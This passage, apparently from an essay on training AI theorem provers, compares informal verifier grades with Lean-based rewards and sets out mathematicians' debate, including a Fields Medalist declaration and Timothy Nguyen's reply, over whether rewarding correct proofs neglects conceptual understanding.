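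These results show that a policy can learn to write strong informal proofs without Lean. They don't include the verifier's false-negative rate, and its grades lack the guarantee that Lean's kernel provides. The grades also depend on style. A correct proof that omits some details can get 0.5, and a proof that cites a published result must also prove that result to get full marks. A short argument that rests on a deep theorem would therefore lose reward here, as it would in a Lean pipeline that demands a proof from the axioms. But a team can change a grading rule by rewriting a paragraph and collecting new grades, whereas adding a missing theory to Mathlib may take thousands of lines.

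### Understanding as the goal

Many mathematicians would object to any of these rewards, however accurate the verifier. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists, including himself. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but call solving problems a "tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then simplified and taught over many years. The signatories fear that mass production of "true/false" statements could damage that process. They were criticizing AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks, not Lean rewards in particular, but rewarding each proof with a 1 or 0 clearly raises the same concern.

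William Thurston expressed this idea in 1994, when he wrote that what mathematicians produce is human understanding (quoted in Collas, 2026). In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Akshay Venkatesh, also a Fields medallist, says that mathematicians risk losing direct experience of understanding as they come to rely on AI.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the declaration but not with its goal. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he grants that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding and argues that standards for it have always changed. Mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs and a classification of finite simple groups too long for any one person to absorb. He writes that a community may need to work together to interpret what an AI system produces,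 as it already does with difficult human proofs.

Nguyen's reply is strongest when a proof contains an idea that someone can later extract. The list of 77,520 domino placements contains no such idea, yet a Lean pipeline with perfect recall would reward it as much as the coloring argument. So removing every false negative would not make the reward favor insight. False negatives would bias the reward against insight only if the pipeline rejected insightful proofs more often than routine ones. That is plausible, since new ideas tend to need new definitions, but none of the audits graded proofs for insight.

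Users may also be able to get proofs in a style other than a policy's default. Petrov and colleagues found that models wrote more concise, less computational or simpler proofs when asked, often with a moderate loss of correctness. Each model still largely kept its characteristic style.
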